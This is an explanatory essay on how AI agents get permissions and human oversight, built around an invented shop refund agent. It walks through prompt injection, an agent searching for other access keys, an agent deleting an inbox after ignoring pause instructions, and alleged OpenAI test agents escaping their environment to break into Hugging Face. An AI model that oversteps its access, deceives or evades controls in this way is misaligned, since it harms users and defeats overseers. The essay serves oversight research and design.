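# Whether AI agents are deliberately built to run with little oversight, and how limits on their permissions reduce the risk

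## How agents get their permissions and their supervision

An AI agent is software in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as searching a mailbox, editing files, running programs or moving money. The model is usually a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while an agent takes the actions itself, often dozens in a row. The person who set the task may look at all of those actions, a few or none.

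An AI agent picks its own steps, whereas ordinary automation follows a script that a programmer wrote. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use. Anthropic develops the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and some of the most detailed figures on how people use agents come from its products. These figures lean heavily towards programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the 998,481 agent actions sampled for Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

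Before an agent starts work, someone has to decide what it may do and when a person will check on it. A permission gives the agent the right to perform a given operation on a given resource, and software enforces it. Human oversight is a person's ability to follow, approve, correct or stop the agent. Permissions and oversight both apply to the loop in which the agent runs.

### The agent loop

The model inside an agent can only produce output, mostly text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and affects things outside itself.

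Bolin (2026), who works on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes its harness in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which returns control to the user. One such turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

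In an invented example, an online kitchenware shop sets up a customer support agent with four tools: read the support inbox, look up an order, issue a refund, and send a reply. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that fetch data from tools that take actions, and this agent has two of each. A customer writes that a teapot arrived cracked.

1. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the four tool descriptions and a request to deal with new mail.
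2. The model requests the inbox. The harness fetches the email and adds its text to the prompt.
3. The model requests the order. The harness queries the database and adds the answer: one teapot, $38, delivered on Tuesday.
4. The model requests a refund of $38. The harness calls the payment system, and the money leaves the shop's account.
5. The model requests a reply to the customer, the harness sends it, and the model ends with a short message that the ticket is closed.

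At step 2, the customer's words go into the same prompt as the shop's instructions, so the model has to tell from context which of them to obey. At step 4, the refund is still only a request, which ordinary software can run, refuse or show to a person first.

The harness also includes the model's limits in its prompt. In Codex, as Bolin explains, an early message describes the sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts which files and networks that commands can access), lists the folders the agent may write to, and gives instructions on when to ask the user for permission. The message only describes the restrictions, which the sandbox enforces. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Users can connect other tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to outside services, but those tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

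### What an agent can reach

Roughly speaking, an agent can do anything that its tools support, its credentials authorise and its network connections allow. Removing the tool, credential or connection that an action depends on prevents the agent from taking it.

Tools are the most visible of the three. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses, where the model can read a receipt but can't submit it unless it is connected to the expense software. Tools also differ in breadth, from one that can only refund a single order to one that can run any command on a computer, and so do nearly anything the computer can.

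Credentials are easier to overlook. When the shop's harness calls the payment system, it sends a login or a key, and the payment system permits whatever the owner of that credential may do. The payment system has no information about the task. Often the login belongs to a person. *Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), finds that people commonly give agents their own personal and workplace credentials. Many also run agents on their own machines under their own user accounts, which lets an agent act as the user with most of the user's access. Developers in a hurry give agents long-lived keys to outside services because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key typically gives anyone who holds it access to the whole service.

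A tool with a modest purpose can have more access than it needs. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an extension that is meant to read one user's documents but connects through a privileged account that can open everyone's.

Suppose the kitchenware shop also takes the quick route and gives its agent the support manager's login. The manager can refund any order for any amount, change delivery addresses and export the customer list. The agent can't export the list for now, because it has no tool for that. But its order tool can open every customer's order, and its refund tool can pay out on any of them. The shop adds a line to the written instructions telling the agent to ask the manager before refunding more than $50, but no software checks that it does.

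Network restrictions determine where data and commands can travel. An agent that queries an order database on a machine with no outside connection can still misread an order, but it can't send the order history to an outside website. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* treats such boundaries as a way to cap the blast radius, or how much damage a failure could do, which is separate from how likely the failure is. Keeping a credential out of the sandbox entirely also prevents anything that happens inside from leaking it.

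Six national cyber security agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, state in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. One of their hypothetical scenarios shows the risk of relying on old approvals. An organisation grants broad access at start-up to an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up account details, and the system keeps relying on that first decision. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the stale approvals to reach account functions that should need a fresh check, and then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

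Some products do set permissions for each action. Users of Claude's apps can mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Anthropic gives the example of a user who lets the agent read a calendar freely but requires approval for every invitation. It is still hard to know the right settings in advance. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that a phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can pick its permissions once and show them to the user at installation. An agent receives its job in a sentence, and the next sentence can change it. To tell a customer where a parcel is, the agent needs only the order tool. For the cracked teapot, it needs permission to refund up to $38 on one order. Under least privilege, the rule that a program holds only the permissions its present task needs, the agent's permissions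 would therefore differ for each email.

### Agency and autonomy

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes agency from autonomy, though people often use "autonomous" for any agent that can do a lot. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which for software depends largely on tools and access. Autonomy is how far the designers intend the agent to operate without its user's involvement.

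Two agents show the difference. One has a calculator and nothing else, and runs all day in the background of an application, working through large volumes of sums that nobody watches. It has high autonomy and very little agency. The other has many tools and stops to ask its user before each step. It has far more agency and much less autonomy. (The essay goes on to grade autonomy in five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer.)

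The shop can adjust agency and autonomy separately. If it removes the refund tool and has the agent draft refund requests for a clerk to enter, it reduces agency. If it keeps the tool but makes the manager click "approve" on each refund, it reduces autonomy and leaves agency unchanged. OWASP lists three root causes of what it calls excessive agency: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. Under the essay's definitions, the first two concern agency and only the last concerns autonomy, so OWASP's use of "agency" is broader than the essay's.

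### Where a person can check the work

A person can look before the agent acts, while it is acting, or afterwards.

Users can supervise an agent beforehand by reading its plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out everything it intends to do, and the user edits and approves the whole plan before anything happens. Anthropic reports that users tend to want to exercise judgement most over the overall strategy. Reviewing a plan suits a programming task whose outline is visible at the start. It suits the shop less well, because a plan for "deal with today's mail" can include little about refunds that depend on emails the agent hasn't opened yet.

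The most common check while an agent works is the permission prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse an action before it runs. By default, Claude Code shows one before it runs a command or changes a file. The user can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that newer Claude Code users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a fair reading, but an interruption is weak evidence that the user caught a danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing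 too much (17%).

The agent can also stop and ask the user for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in only 11% it sought approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic concedes that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

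Once an agent has finished, people can review its work and check the log. A programmer can read the changes an agent made and undo them, since software projects keep every earlier version. The shop's manager can read a list of the day's refunds, but the money has already been paid out by then. The shop's log also names the wrong person, because the agent used the manager's login and the payment system recorded the manager as the one who paid. NIST calls the result of shared credentials an accountability gap.

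In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents that its customers had built, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Apparent human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, though "involved" could mean anything from careful approval to a glance. Claude estimated these figures from the traffic that one company, Anthropic, could see in late 2025 and early 2026. The six cyber agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, ask for a human to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions qualify.

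### Four sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action and draws its examples from the company's internal incident log.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. One agent at Anthropic hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other access keys without asking. Overeagerness is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. The shop's agent would be overeager if it refunded the teapot and then refunded the rest of the customer's order to make up for the trouble.

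An agent may make an honest mistake about what it is acting on, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. When a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", the agent chose the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have been a colleague's. At the shop, two customers share a surname, and the agent gives $38 to the wrong one.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's. In Anthropic's standard example, an agent searching an inbox reads an email with instructions to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The shop is badly exposed because its agent has to read emails from strangers and has a tool that pays out money.

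The last source is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. For example, a support model that had come to value closing tickets over resolving them correctly might refund every complaint and write its notes to avoid scrutiny. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice. It has since published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems, so its earlier statement is now weak evidence that the problem is absent.

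A user can also ask for something harmful, through malice or carelessness, which Anthropic counts as a separate risk. In all these cases, the agent does the damage through a tool call it was able to make. The shop's owners chose to give it the four tools and the manager's login, and to state the $50 rule only in its instructions. Such choices raise two questions. In what sense is the risk from an agent deliberate, when people decide how much it may do and how rarely anyone checks it? And how much do limits on its permissions reduce that risk, and how much do they hinder its work?

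## Who sets an agent's autonomy, and in what sense the risk is deliberate

Someone who calls the risk from AI agents deliberately engineered could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

In the mildest sense, "deliberate" means that somebody wanted the agent to work without a person checking each step. This is true of the kitchenware shop, whose owners set up a support agent so that nobody would have to deal with every email about a cracked teapot. Product designs, default settings and advertising all count as evidence of this intention, even if they don't mention danger.

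A stronger claim is that somebody foresaw the risk and accepted it. The shop's manager may know that the agent will sometimes refund the wrong customer, and decide that the saved hours are worth losing $38 occasionally. Evidence for this would be a decision to go ahead after the manager had written or read a warning, or after similar incidents. A warning written after the damage would not show that anyone foresaw it.

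The strongest claim is that somebody intended the risk itself. This would be true of an owner who set up the agent to pay refunds to an accomplice. To show it of a company that sells agents, one would have to find a motive for wanting its customers exposed, or a design choice that makes no sense unless harm was the aim. Proof that the company intended the autonomy isn't enough, since a car maker intends its cars to be fast without intending the crashes.

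### One agent at five levels

Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. They illustrate this with five versions of one agent that differ only in the role left to the user. Every version has the same model, which can operate a computer through its screen, the same tools for browsing the web, running code and writing documents, and the same request, to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the US economy.

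The same exercise applies to the refund agent. In every version, the agent has the same model, four tools and manager's login.

When the user is an operator, a clerk does the support work and the agent helps on request. The clerk opens the email about the teapot, asks the agent to find the order, and decides on a refund. The agent might suggest $38, but it pays nothing until the clerk tells it to. Feng and his co-authors think this level suits both high-stakes work that needs expertise and people still learning the job.

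When the user is a collaborator, the user and the agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan for the day's mail and the clerk edits it, giving the agent the tickets about missing parcels and keeping those about breakages. They then work in parallel. The clerk can see what the agent is doing on each ticket and take over any of them.

When the user is a consultant, the agent plans and carries out all the work and asks for the manager's views along the way. It might ask whether customers with broken china usually prefer a refund or a replacement. The manager can pause the agent and request changes only by messaging it, and may be unable to take over a ticket directly.

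The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs sign-off for an action. The manager lists the actions that need sign-off in advance, such as refunds over $50. The agent can therefore refund a $38 teapot without the manager seeing it. For a $90 casserole dish, the agent decides to give a refund and then asks the manager to approve or reject it. One danger at this level is that a bored manager approves every request without checking it.

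An observer can only read the log and press an emergency stop. The agent refunds both the teapot and the casserole dish. If the payment system rejects a refund, the agent retries or looks for another way to pay.

The agent's agency is the same at every level. The manager's login would always permit a $5,000 refund, and the levels differ only in how likely a person is to see it first. The essay advises caution about the observer level, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. It allows two exceptions, neither of which covers a shop that pays out real money: material so complicated that human intervention would make the result worse, and closed environments such as simulations, where mistakes can't reach the outside world.

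The argument shows that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy, but even the mildest claim needs slightly more than that. A developer who copies a sample project without thinking about supervision also sets a level, but unintentionally.

The essay's proposal for measuring autonomy is also flawed, because it measures how much help an agent needs, whereas the essay defines autonomy by how much involvement the designers intended. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a threshold, *T*, a standby user gives it approvals and rejections in the next round, then preferences and feedback in the one after, and so on until the score reaches *T*. The least involvement that gets it there determines its level. A poor refund agent built to run unattended would fail on its own and get a low autonomy rating, which would be falsely reassuring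 because nobody at the shop was checking its work. This matters because the three researchers want to use such tests to issue certificates that cap the level at which an agent may operate.

A designer's intention can also fail to take effect. The shop's $50 rule is meant to make the manager an approver of larger refunds, but no software blocks them. Whenever the model overlooks the rule, the manager becomes an observer who finds out from the log. Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, had a worse experience of this kind with an agent called OpenClaw. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox, but in the real one it ignored instructions to pause and ask for confirmation, and deleted everything. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

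In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic instead argues that the model, the user and the product together determine autonomy, so it is a feature of each deployment and can't be known beforehand from the model alone. That description seems right, but in Claude Code, Anthropic makes both the model and the product. It trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, decides which approval settings exist, and picks the default. The user chooses among those settings, so the developer still makes most of the decisions.

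The shop's owners bear more of the responsibility, because a model developer can't know that the payment login belongs to the manager or that the refund tool has no upper limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) accordingly gives separate recommendations to the builders of agents and to the organisations that deploy them.

### How much autonomy people grant

The same Anthropic study has the best figures on what people do with these choices. It draws on two sets of data. The first is a sample of single tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers built. It spans thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't reliably link the calls into sessions, so it has to judge each call in isolation. The second covers only one product, Claude Code, but Anthropic can follow its sessions from start to finish.

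Full automatic approval is more common among Claude Code users with 750 sessions than among newer users, which Anthropic interprets as a steady accumulation of trust. Anthropic adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may simply have been changing the settings to suit their preferences.

The curve may also partly compare different people and so overstate how much any one person changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to switch off approvals from the start.

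Claude Code's longest turns, the stretches it runs between stops, also became longer. The median turn hardly changed, at around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people perhaps returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

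The rise was smooth across model releases. Better models alone would probably have caused a jump at each release, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. Turn length is a crude measure of autonomy, since a faster model does the same work in a shorter turn.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. By comparison, only about one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

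Anthropic concedes that these two durations aren't directly comparable, because METR's figure measures how hard a task is for a person and a turn's length is elapsed time. A bigger problem is that METR's figure is for a 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time may be useful to a programmer who tests what it produces, but it would be disastrous if it had a payment login and nobody was watching it. A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a model's failures would do or whether anyone would catch them, and how much autonomy the model can handle depends on both.

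For the customers' agents, Claude scored each sampled tool call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. The most autonomous work was mostly routine. Checking whether a computer system was running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Agents that sort customer service requests, rather like the shop's, also scored above 6 for autonomy. Few clusters scored high on both, but Anthropic expects that to change as agents spread beyond programming.

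The figures showing less human involvement on complex tasks than on simple ones matter most here, but they are among the least reliable. Claude inferred them from the text surrounding each call. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect the underlying traffic for privacy reasons, so they validated the method on internal data where they could. When Claude classified a call as having no human involved, it was nearly always right. But it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds.

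The sample could also understate human oversight, because a customer's staff may review an agent's output where Anthropic can't see it. It counts individual calls, so an agent that takes hundreds of small steps has far more weight than one that finishes in three. Anthropic also couldn't separate real work from tests.

### Why people check less

The study is compatible with several explanations for the decline in checking, and they put the decision in different hands.

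Developers help determine an agent's autonomy even when users switch the checks off. Experienced users of Claude Code often told it to stop asking for approval, but they did so with a setting that Anthropic had built for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made automatic approval, with an automated check for risky actions, the default on several plans. Users on those plans who change nothing see fewer prompts because Anthropic chose that default.

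Tests and customers may also reward unattended work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng and co-authors, suggests that developers concentrate on automation partly because the usual benchmarks score only whether an agent completes a task accurately by itself. One of these, TheAgentCompany, has 175 tasks modelled on the work of an employee at a software company. An agent gains nothing on such a test by stopping to ask a sensible question, and may fail if nobody is there to answer. Buyers also seem to want agents that work unattended. The always-on agents Goldman covered are promoted as working while their owners sleep. A company that advertises unattended work must intend it, so advertising is the most direct evidence for the mildest claim, though it can't show how much of the decline in checking is due to demand.

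The third explanation is that long tasks make step-by-step approval impractical even when people want it, because a turn with hundreds of tool calls would need hundreds of approvals. Anthropic gives this as one likely reason human involvement is lower on complex tasks. It also suspects that experienced users, who grant agents more freedom anyway, assign more of the complex tasks. It can't separate the two effects because it doesn't know how experienced the people behind its customers' agents are.

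Long tasks make only one kind of check impractical, though. Nobody can sensibly approve 400 refunds one at a time, but however long the task runs, the manager can approve a plan in the morning or have the payment system refuse anything over $50. A developer who removes the approval prompts and puts nothing in their place has made a choice that the length of the task didn't require.

All three explanations could be true at once, and the study cannot show how much each contributed to the change. Anthropic still draws a policy lesson from it. The company advises against rules that would require people to approve every action, arguing that they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so this position serves its interests, but it is hard to fault as far as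 it goes, provided somebody checks that the monitoring is real.

### The case against full autonomy

By 2025, researchers had described the dangers of unsupervised agents in some detail. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, reviewed agent products, their marketing and earlier research. They also considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety.

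Mitchell and colleagues start from the known tendency of language models to produce false statements that look correct. A person can notice a falsehood in a chatbot's answer before acting on it. When the model itself selects tools and acts, the same tendency leads to wrong actions, and later actions build on them. More autonomy means more such steps and fewer chances for someone to intervene. The researchers conclude that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. For example, an agent that can reach a bank account to make purchases could also drain it.

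They list the "by-design lack of human oversight" over each action among the sources of danger. This is the mildest claim about deliberateness, and they link it directly to harms they call foreseeable. In a 2025 article for MIT Technology Review, they said more bluntly that the feature being sold is the vulnerability.

They do find that benefits can grow with autonomy for five of the values, including efficiency and assistance to users. But they see "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, and prefer semi-autonomous systems over which people retain some control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. This is a strong argument for human judgement wherever a single mistake could be catastrophic,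 but a weaker one for tasks where mistakes do little harm.

Whether an agent counts as "fully autonomous" depends on the scale used. Mitchell and colleagues grade systems by how much of the program the model controls, and at their top level the model writes new code and runs it. The shop's agent can't write code, so it stays one level below the top even if nobody ever looks at its work. The five-role scale grades by the user's role instead, so the same unwatched agent would be at the top. A coding agent that asks permission before each command is at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, but no higher than the approver level on the five-role scale.

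Taken literally, their scale puts Claude Code and Codex among the systems that nobody should build. The narrower definition in their introduction covers only systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent inside a secure sandbox is acceptable. Under that definition, they are mainly arguing for limits that the agent can't override, which is much easier to defend than a ban on code-writing agents.

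Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who favour full autonomy. Some of these people hope that it would teach scientists about human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous by nature, and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should keep some control over general intelligence too. That won't persuade anyone who thinks human intervention would make the results worse, a possibility that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes seriously when information is too complex for the user to follow. Mitchell and colleagues make a good case that the kinds of harm were foreseeable, but they don't measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy, so they don't show how much of it a developer should have expected.

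### Foreseeable, foreseen and intended

Evidence that a particular developer foresaw the risk and went ahead is harder to find, but some exists. AutoGPT, an early agent built on a language model, had a "continuous mode" that a user could start with one command. *Why I Fired My AI Agent*, a New Atlantis article by a writer who tried it, recounts that the developers called the mode potentially dangerous and warned that the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They strongly recommended running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. So they intended the autonomy and released the feature knowing the danger. Each user then had to decide whether to accept the risk, and this writer deleted everything.

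Margaret Mitchell made a broader accusation in an interview for the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*. She said that companies develop and deploy agents without seriously dealing with the lack of matching advances in security and privacy "to handle foreseeable negative outcomes". This is an expert's judgement of the industry, and it doesn't show what any one company knew.

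On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI was well aware that its models behave unpredictably and can take destructive or deceptive actions to finish a task, and that during training and experiments OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections that it builds into its public models. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped the test environment, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

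In law, it is generally easier to prove that a harm was "foreseeable" than that it was "foreseen". A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the same position would have anticipated it, whether or not this one did. California argues both, and supports the claim that the harm was foreseen by alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers both accepting a risk after seeing the signs and carelessly failing to see them.

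The alleged removal of safeguards may have an innocent explanation, though it sounds like the most damaging allegation. A developer measuring how well a model can hack needs the model to attempt the test, and a safeguard that makes it refuse would spoil the measurement. The harder question is whether the test environment and the monitoring made up for the missing safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in August that its experimental models had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

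California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. Incidents from before July would be strong evidence that OpenAI foresaw something like the attack, while later ones would be relevant to its honesty and to what it can foresee now. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that Bonta also cites reports from October and November in which OpenAI described how hard its agents are to supervise. Those reports call for the same caution because they came out after the attack.

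Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. His point about other labs may be a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it is an awkward answer to the claim that the risk was foreseeable, because if every lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI could have anticipated it.

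The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under California's public nuisance provisions, which cover interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, court orders to end them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the competition law.

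These were all still allegations in late November 2026. Bonta was still introducing the case to his newsletter readers on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). It appears that no court had ruled by then and that OpenAI had not formally answered.

Four advocacy groups have brought a wider case under the same competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites reports that, after July, several of these companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of events in which their models acted without human intervention. If a court accepts those numbers, the companies will find it very hard to argue that the next such event was unforeseeable.

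The evidence that developers intended the risk itself is much weaker. OpenAI built controls to isolate its test models, even if they failed, and AutoGPT's developers told people to use a virtual machine. Developers who wanted the damage would have had no reason to take these precautions. Some users may want it, however. One of the riskiest clusters in Anthropic's sample consisted of tool calls that planted backdoors, disguised as ordinary software features, to steal access keys. These calls averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic believes that many such cases were security tests. In any that weren't, someone intended the harm itself, most likely the person giving the agent its instructions.

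## What human approval of single actions catches

In principle, the permission prompt is a strong safeguard because it can stop a bad action whatever the cause. The manager of the kitchenware shop can refuse a refund whether the model proposed it too readily or because of instructions in a stranger's email.

But the manager has to read the prompt, work out what the action would do, notice that it doesn't fit the task, and refuse it. Suppose the shop sets its payment system to hold every refund for approval, and the manager sees "Refund order 4417: $38.00". If the agent has confused two customers with the same surname, the prompt looks the same as a correct one. To catch the mistake, the manager has to open the email and check the name against the order, which is most of the work the shop wanted the agent to do.

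### Why approval wears out

People who have to approve many actions stop looking closely at them, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, developers who get approval prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of a project.

Agents also work faster than people can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who is trying to get something done and is also supposed to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, while keeping track of a plan that may change.

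Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative format. Some products have better displays, such as a preview of the exact lines that will change, but use them for file edits and whole plans. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that gave too little information to judge the action. One showed the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, a few of which also involved an uninformative prompt. Some of these users had turned on a mode that approves everything, to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Because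 all 290 reports involve harm, they can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. Each time an agent is right, its user has more reason to click "approve" the next time. Mitchell and colleagues also mention anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. This applies to permission prompts because they always present the agent's choice first.

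The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much the same problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automated a process because they thought the operator unreliable, then kept the operator on to catch the automation's mistakes. Taking away the easy parts of the job could make the hard parts harder. Operators who no longer ran the plant lost practice and lost track of its current state. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing.

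Bainbridge cited studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happened on it. A permission prompt requires a response, but that doesn't guarantee attention either. Operators were traditionally made to write readings in a log to keep them attentive, and Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

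### The experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published a controlled experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

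The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other cells in this table were calculated by subtraction.

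| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but about 5% of those it allowed, where a second check would have been most useful.

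People also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, though part of the drop could be because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. Shorter sessions alone wouldn't have fixed the problem, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

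The experiment has several limits. Anthropic paid for the study and published it to support a product decision, although the vendor ran it. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, so they may have been more careless than a programmer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The experiment also measured only whether dangerous commands were caught. Software that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a figure for harmless commands blocked by mistake. In an earlier Anthropic test, a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff.

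An independent experiment suggests that people can do much better than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. They most often approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed. Without that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreaching actions.

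Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers had code to write. Yan described every action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and the whole day involved only 18 prompts. Overreach was also common enough to keep people alert. Participants spent about 142 seconds supervising in total, or eight seconds per action, so a fairly quick look can catch a good deal under those conditions, though few programmers work under them.

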